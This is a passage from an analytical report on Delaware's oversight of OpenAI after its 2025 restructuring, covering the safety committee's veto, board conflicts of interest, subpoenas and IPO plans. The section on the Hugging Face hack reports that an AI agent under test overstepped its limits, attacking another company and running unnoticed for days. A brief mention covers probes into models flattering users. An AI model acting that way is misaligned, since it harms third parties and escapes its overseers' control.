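2. **Its members may weigh only the mission.** Lost sales, a falling share price and an investor's anger are all off limits. The danger that a less careful developer would take the lead is not, because that could affect whether AGI benefits humanity.
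3. **The PBC's board cannot approve the release over the committee's objection.** It can supply more evidence or fix the model. The same mission-only rule binds its directors, and the PBC must give the SSC an effective right of approval by contract.
4. **Jennings can go to court if the committee gives in for commercial reasons.** She would sue the nonprofit's directors for breaching their duty to the mission.

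The second step shows the main limit of the safety rule. The rule forbids a motive, but people who want to release a model for the money can usually argue that releasing it would benefit humanity. OpenAI's leaders may believe that argument, since the company has long held that it must stay at the frontier to do any good. Jennings would need good records to prove that money was the real reason, so Not For Private Gain calls on the attorneys general to require the SSC to document its reasoning when it makes each important decision.

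The committee's independence is also incomplete. Three of its four members at the time of the deal were also PBC directors. Shareholders could not vote any of them off the SSC, because it is a committee of the nonprofit. The nonprofit's full board is a more likely source of pressure, since boards can ordinarily change who sits on their committees. California's memorandum requires advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, and Jennings's announcement says she will receive notice of "significant changes in corporate governance." Neither provision obviously covers the board replacing a member who resists it with one who is more compliant.

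Outsiders also can't tell exactly how far the SSC's authority extends, because OpenAI has not published the September 15, 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board that defines it. The contract that gives the committee its right of approval is not public either. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. The Statement's definition is of limited help because it is partly circular: safety and security issues include whatever the SSC does, and the SSC deals with safety and security.

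The secrecy is hard to justify, but it does not mean the powers are weak. The committee's authority to halt a release is explicit and public, and Kolter later testified that the committee had formally requested delays twice. The California memorandum entitles Bonta to a copy of the contract, so at least one regulator can check it. A committee could also use a loose definition to its advantage by reading it broadly, but a timid one could read it narrowly, and the public would have trouble showing that it was wrong.

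*The OpenAI Governance Transition* argues that the SSC is stronger than anything OpenAI's rival Anthropic is required to have. Anthropic has a trust that will eventually choose most of its directors, but no outside committee with a required veto over releases. The comparison is fair in terms of formal powers. Fried and Reiter add that a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can dismiss its mission guardians, an option OpenAI's investors lack.

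Fried and Reiter worry that people who answer to no one may harm both investors and their own cause, and they offer two examples. In 2021, the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, then a subsidiary of Unilever, announced that its ice cream would no longer be sold in Israeli-occupied territory. After a long fight, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling there permanently. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, apparently in part over safety. Altman soon returned, and all but one of that board's directors left.

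Two cases are limited evidence, and neither involved a committee stopping a product for safety reasons. OpenAI's directors also answer to two attorneys general. Still, the events of 2023 suggest that formal powers may not be enough. The board had the legal right to fire its chief executive, but it could not uphold the decision once employees and investors opposed it. The SSC could face similar pressure if it blocked a model worth tens of billions of dollars.

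### Access, reports and notice

The nonprofit needs information, and people who understand it, to judge a model. Jennings required the PBC to give it access to advanced research, intellectual property, models and employees, along with operational support. Not For Private Gain reports that the PBC must provide this free of charge under a Support and Services Agreement, which is not public. Under California's text, the nonprofit's board also decides any disagreement between the two sides about what the nonprofit reasonably needs. That right is strong on paper, but the nonprofit has to ask for what it needs, and a part-time board with no technical staff of its own might not know what to ask for.

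Other conditions keep Jennings informed:

- **Public reports.** The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Delaware law does not require this of an ordinary PBC.
- **Meetings.** Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to her office twice a year, and senior PBC executives every quarter.
- **Advance notice.** The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a reduction in the rights of Class N stock. Jennings can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense.

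The notice requirement matters because the nonprofit's control may not be permanent. The California memorandum expressly lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to ever give up the Class N stock. Three weeks' notice is little time to analyze a transaction of this size, since the review of the recapitalization took a year, but it is enough to ask a judge for a temporary order.

One condition, which came directly out of the September 2025 letter about ChatGPT and vulnerable users, requires OpenAI to continue taking measures to reduce risks to "teens and others." It sets no standard for how much protection is enough, but it suggests that the attorneys general think safety includes preventing harm to individual users as well as catastrophes.

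### The lost right to govern AGI

Jennings did not preserve OpenAI's earlier commitment that the nonprofit would govern AGI. Under the old arrangement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept it off the market if it thought that was best for humanity. Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any that reach human-level intelligence, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. An independent panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have achieved AGI. Microsoft's rights to the company's confidential research methods end with that verification or in 2030, whichever comes first, Fortune (2025) reported.

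The nonprofit still has some influence over AGI. The SSC can halt the release of an AGI model, as it can any other, and the nonprofit chooses the directors who would decide how to sell it. Not For Private Gain, which calls the change "a poignant loss," concedes that nonprofit governance of AGI would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public. Investors would be reluctant to put money into a company that might give up its most valuable product.

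But a veto over unsafe releases is much narrower than a right to govern. An AGI could be entirely safe and still make a small number of shareholders enormously rich while putting millions of people out of work. Under the old commitment, the nonprofit could have withheld that AGI from commercial use or shared it on different terms, because the mission is to benefit all of humanity. The SSC would have no clear ground to object, since unequal wealth is not obviously a matter of safety or security. The nonprofit would now have to either persuade the PBC's directors to share the gains more widely or replace them.

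## Monitoring and enforcement since October 2025

Jennings lost her best leverage when the recapitalization closed, because she could no longer delay it. Since then she has had to find out whether OpenAI is keeping its promises and convince the company that she would sue if it didn't. She gave that warning within days, telling the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" (as quoted by Not For Private Gain) and telling Delaware Public Media, "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit." A year later, the strongest step her office had taken was issuing a subpoena.

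### How Delaware can check on OpenAI

Jennings's office planned to monitor OpenAI every quarter, alongside the California attorney general's office. But she still depends heavily on what OpenAI chooses to tell her. The PBC writes its own annual report on the mission, and the nonprofit itself has to recognize when a planned change requires 21 days' notice. Not For Private Gain urged both attorneys general not to rely only on the company's account of its own compliance.

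They can also get information by subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. A company that objects generally has to persuade a court to narrow the subpoena or throw it out.

Jennings's last resort is a lawsuit, and the conditions made some lawsuits simpler. Not For Private Gain pointed out that she can now sue over a broken promise as well as a breach of the directors' general duties. But the easiest promises to enforce are not the most important ones. If OpenAI failed to publish its annual report, a judge would probably just order it to publish one. Proving that the SSC let a dangerous model go out for commercial reasons would be much harder. Unwinding the recapitalization also becomes less realistic as more people buy shares in the PBC.

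The California Department of Justice also said in writing that Bonta's position was "contingent upon the accuracy of" what OpenAI had disclosed, so he would have good grounds to object again if the company had misled him.

### Directors and their conflicts of interest

On September 9, 2026, seven weeks before Delaware's deadline for a second director outside the PBC's board, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board only. He and Kolter, the SSC's chair, are the two nonprofit-only directors that Jennings required. The appointment fits California's condition less exactly, because that condition refers to a "current" director and Christiano was new. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a one-year assessment by critics based on California's memorandum, accepts that the appointment met the requirement.

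Critics complain that OpenAI did the bare minimum, and did it during an uproar over its safety practices. OpenAI had to appoint someone by late October anyway, and it could have chosen a less qualified person, though the timing does look convenient. Jennings had told Delaware Public Media that one of the independent directors would be a safety expert, which Christiano is, and that she expected this person to report any problems immediately.

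The number of directors who sit on both boards grew over the same period. In July 2026, the banking and finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both. *OpenAI Report Card* counts 11 directors on the nonprofit's board, nine of whom also sit on the PBC's. Without the July appointments, the other two, Kolter and Christiano, would have been two of nine directors instead of two of 11. Delaware's condition sets a minimum number of separate directors, not a minimum share, so OpenAI can dilute their votes by enlarging the board and still meet the condition.

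It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has complied with the condition that most PBC directors be independent. Evidence from Musk's lawsuit drew attention to several directors' outside interests. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that about two months after the deal, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, also runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners.

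Altman is part of management, so he could not count as independent, and the conditions also keep him off the PBC's audit, compensation and nominating committees. D'Angelo and Taylor are harder to judge, because their outside interests might be too small to affect their judgment, or they might have stayed out of the relevant decisions. The critics call these deals a pattern of self-dealing, but Delaware law allows directors to have an interest in a deal if it is fair. Because the PBC's own board decides who is independent, Not For Private Gain had asked the attorneys general to scrutinize those decisions.

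### The committee's resources, the mission and the public report

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain said that giving the SSC full-time staff and outside experts would show that OpenAI took the committee seriously. It thought part-time directors could not realistically oversee thousands of employees without such help. Its September 2026 update concluded that the nonprofit might lack the staff and access it needed, but acknowledged that much of the relevant information was not public. This gives Jennings a reason to ask about staffing at her next meeting, but it is not evidence of a breach. The committee's two formal requests for delays suggest that it is at least willing to use its powers.

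The critics also point to four safety teams that OpenAI closed: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. They say the closures happened over roughly two years, so not all of them can have followed the recapitalization. None of the conditions that Jennings announced requires OpenAI to keep a particular team. The closures could still weaken the SSC, because its members need people inside the company to run tests and explain the results, and they can use their override only on problems they hear about.

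*OpenAI Report Card* makes the more alarming charge that the company "quietly removed" safety from its mission-statement language during the restructuring. OpenAI does not appear to have cut the word from the mission in its certificate, which would have changed the text that the conditions protect. The mission in the nonprofit's articles already did not mention safety when Not For Private Gain quoted it six months before the deal closed, and the PBC took on the same mission.

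The deleted wording therefore probably came from another filing or description of the mission. Its removal may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it gives Jennings little to enforce. The safety rule in the certificate is also more useful to her than a word in a mission statement, because it governs how directors make decisions.

When Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026, the PBC had not published its first annual report on the mission, but the report was not late because a full year had not yet passed. A short, flattering report might satisfy the condition, but the group wants OpenAI to disclose the size of the warrant, the documents that define the SSC's powers, and the company's plan for carrying out the stop-and-assist commitment. It also wants OpenAI to explain how directors who sit on both boards handle their divided loyalties. Jennings could ask for all of this in private, but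 the public, whose interests she represents, would then have to trust her judgment of the answers.

### The Hugging Face hack and the Delaware subpoena

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing hacked the technology company Hugging Face and kept going for days without OpenAI noticing, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In August, OpenAI said it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems.

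The agent did its damage during testing, so halting a release, the SSC's best-known power, would not have prevented it. But the committee also oversees safety and security practices in model development and can require new safeguards there. The hack therefore raises questions covered by Delaware's conditions: what the committee knew about how OpenAI contained its test agents, whether it had asked for stronger controls, and how soon the company informed it.

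Delaware's Department of Justice has opened its own inquiry into the hack and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, Baker (2026) reported on November 2 in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. The subpoena requests evidence and is not a finding that OpenAI broke a condition, and the inquiry may not concern the conditions at all. If Delaware is using its authority over charities, the central question is whether the nonprofit's directors did their duty, while under consumer protection law it is more likely to be whether OpenAI misled or endangered its customers. Jennings relied on both kinds of authority in her September 2025 letter about ChatGPT, so she could do the same here.

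In California, Bonta revealed in early October 2026 that he had served his own subpoena as part of a wider investigation into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. His investigation covers more than the Hugging Face hack, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes a series of incidents. Alabama had opened an investigation in August, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14.

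In the largest state investigation, a coalition of 42 attorneys general led by New York's Letitia James served OpenAI with a broad subpoena on June 12, a month before the hack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. The subpoena covers advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, its handling of health data and of minors, and its models' tendency to flatter users. These are mostly consumer protection matters, which any state can investigate, but Delaware and California can also ask whether the nonprofit is controlling the PBC as it promised to.

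### OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public

In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed plans for an initial public offering with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*.

The filing alone probably did not require 21 days' notice to Delaware, because selling ordinary shares to the public would not change the PBC's mission, the Class N stock or the nonprofit's power to appoint every director. Jennings would be entitled to notice if OpenAI weakened the Class N stock to make the offering more attractive. She should also hear about any other significant governance change that comes with a listing.

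The offering would slightly reduce the nonprofit's share of the votes. If its stake has already fallen to 22.3% and the PBC issues new shares equal to 5% of the enlarged company, the nonprofit would hold about 21.2%. If its shares count in votes to remove a director, its opponents would need about 85% of the other votes instead of 86%.

A listing could affect enforcement more by giving smaller stockholders the right to sue. Under section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, stockholders can sue over a PBC's duty to balance profit against its public purpose only if together they own at least 2% of its shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. For a $500 billion company, a listing would therefore reduce the threshold from $10 billion to $2 million. Those stockholders could sue to defend the mission, but most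 investors would be more likely to complain that the PBC was giving up too much profit. The safety rule would protect directors from such complaints on safety and security issues, but directors would be more exposed on other issues.

Going public would also force OpenAI to disclose more. A prospectus has to describe a company's classes of stock and its significant dealings with its own directors, which could answer some of the questions about conflicts of interest. Critics want regulators to act before then. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), Aguilar and Bracy, two members of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, call on the SEC to get involved. According to the Economic Security Project, critics also asked Bonta in a coalition letter for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the offering. Jennings has already received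 one from Moelis. Publishing it would have few drawbacks for her and would let outsiders judge whether a new one is necessary.

### Musk's defeat and the 2026 election

Musk's lawsuit did not change the agreement. In April 2026, a few weeks before the trial, OpenAI asked Jennings and Bonta to investigate what it called Musk's "improper and anti-competitive behavior," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The request was awkward because both officials were responsible for monitoring OpenAI. The jury rejected Musk's case, as PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* noted in June.

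The verdict should not stop Jennings from suing OpenAI's directors herself, because she had taken part in Musk's case only by filing an amicus brief and Musk could not forfeit the public's claim by losing. Critics were still checking the company against the 2025 conditions that autumn, and the trial had given them and the attorneys general new evidence about the directors' business interests.

Whether Delaware sues depends largely on who is Attorney General, and Jennings was up for reelection in 2026. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reported that The Statehouse Fund launched a $500,000 campaign in August to support her in the Democratic primary. The fund had received $525,000 from Public First Action, to which OpenAI's rival Anthropic had given $40 million since February. Anthropic said its donations could not be used to influence the election of any candidate.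 The ads praised Jennings's lawsuits against the Trump administration and did not appear to mention AI.

Jennings's main opponent, the civil rights lawyer Dwayne Bensing, accused her of "cozying up" to companies she should be regulating. Her campaign manager called the fund "a pro-regulation group" and said that OpenAI's safety obligations would not exist without her. The money creates an unusual conflict of interest because it came indirectly from a competitor of OpenAI, which Jennings oversees. Any influence would presumably make her tougher on OpenAI. But Bensing was no softer on the company, since he argued that the recapitalization had made the public less safe.

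Jennings was still in office on November 25, according to the Delaware Department of Justice (2026). The next term begins in January 2027, and whoever serves it will decide what to do with the evidence from the subpoena.
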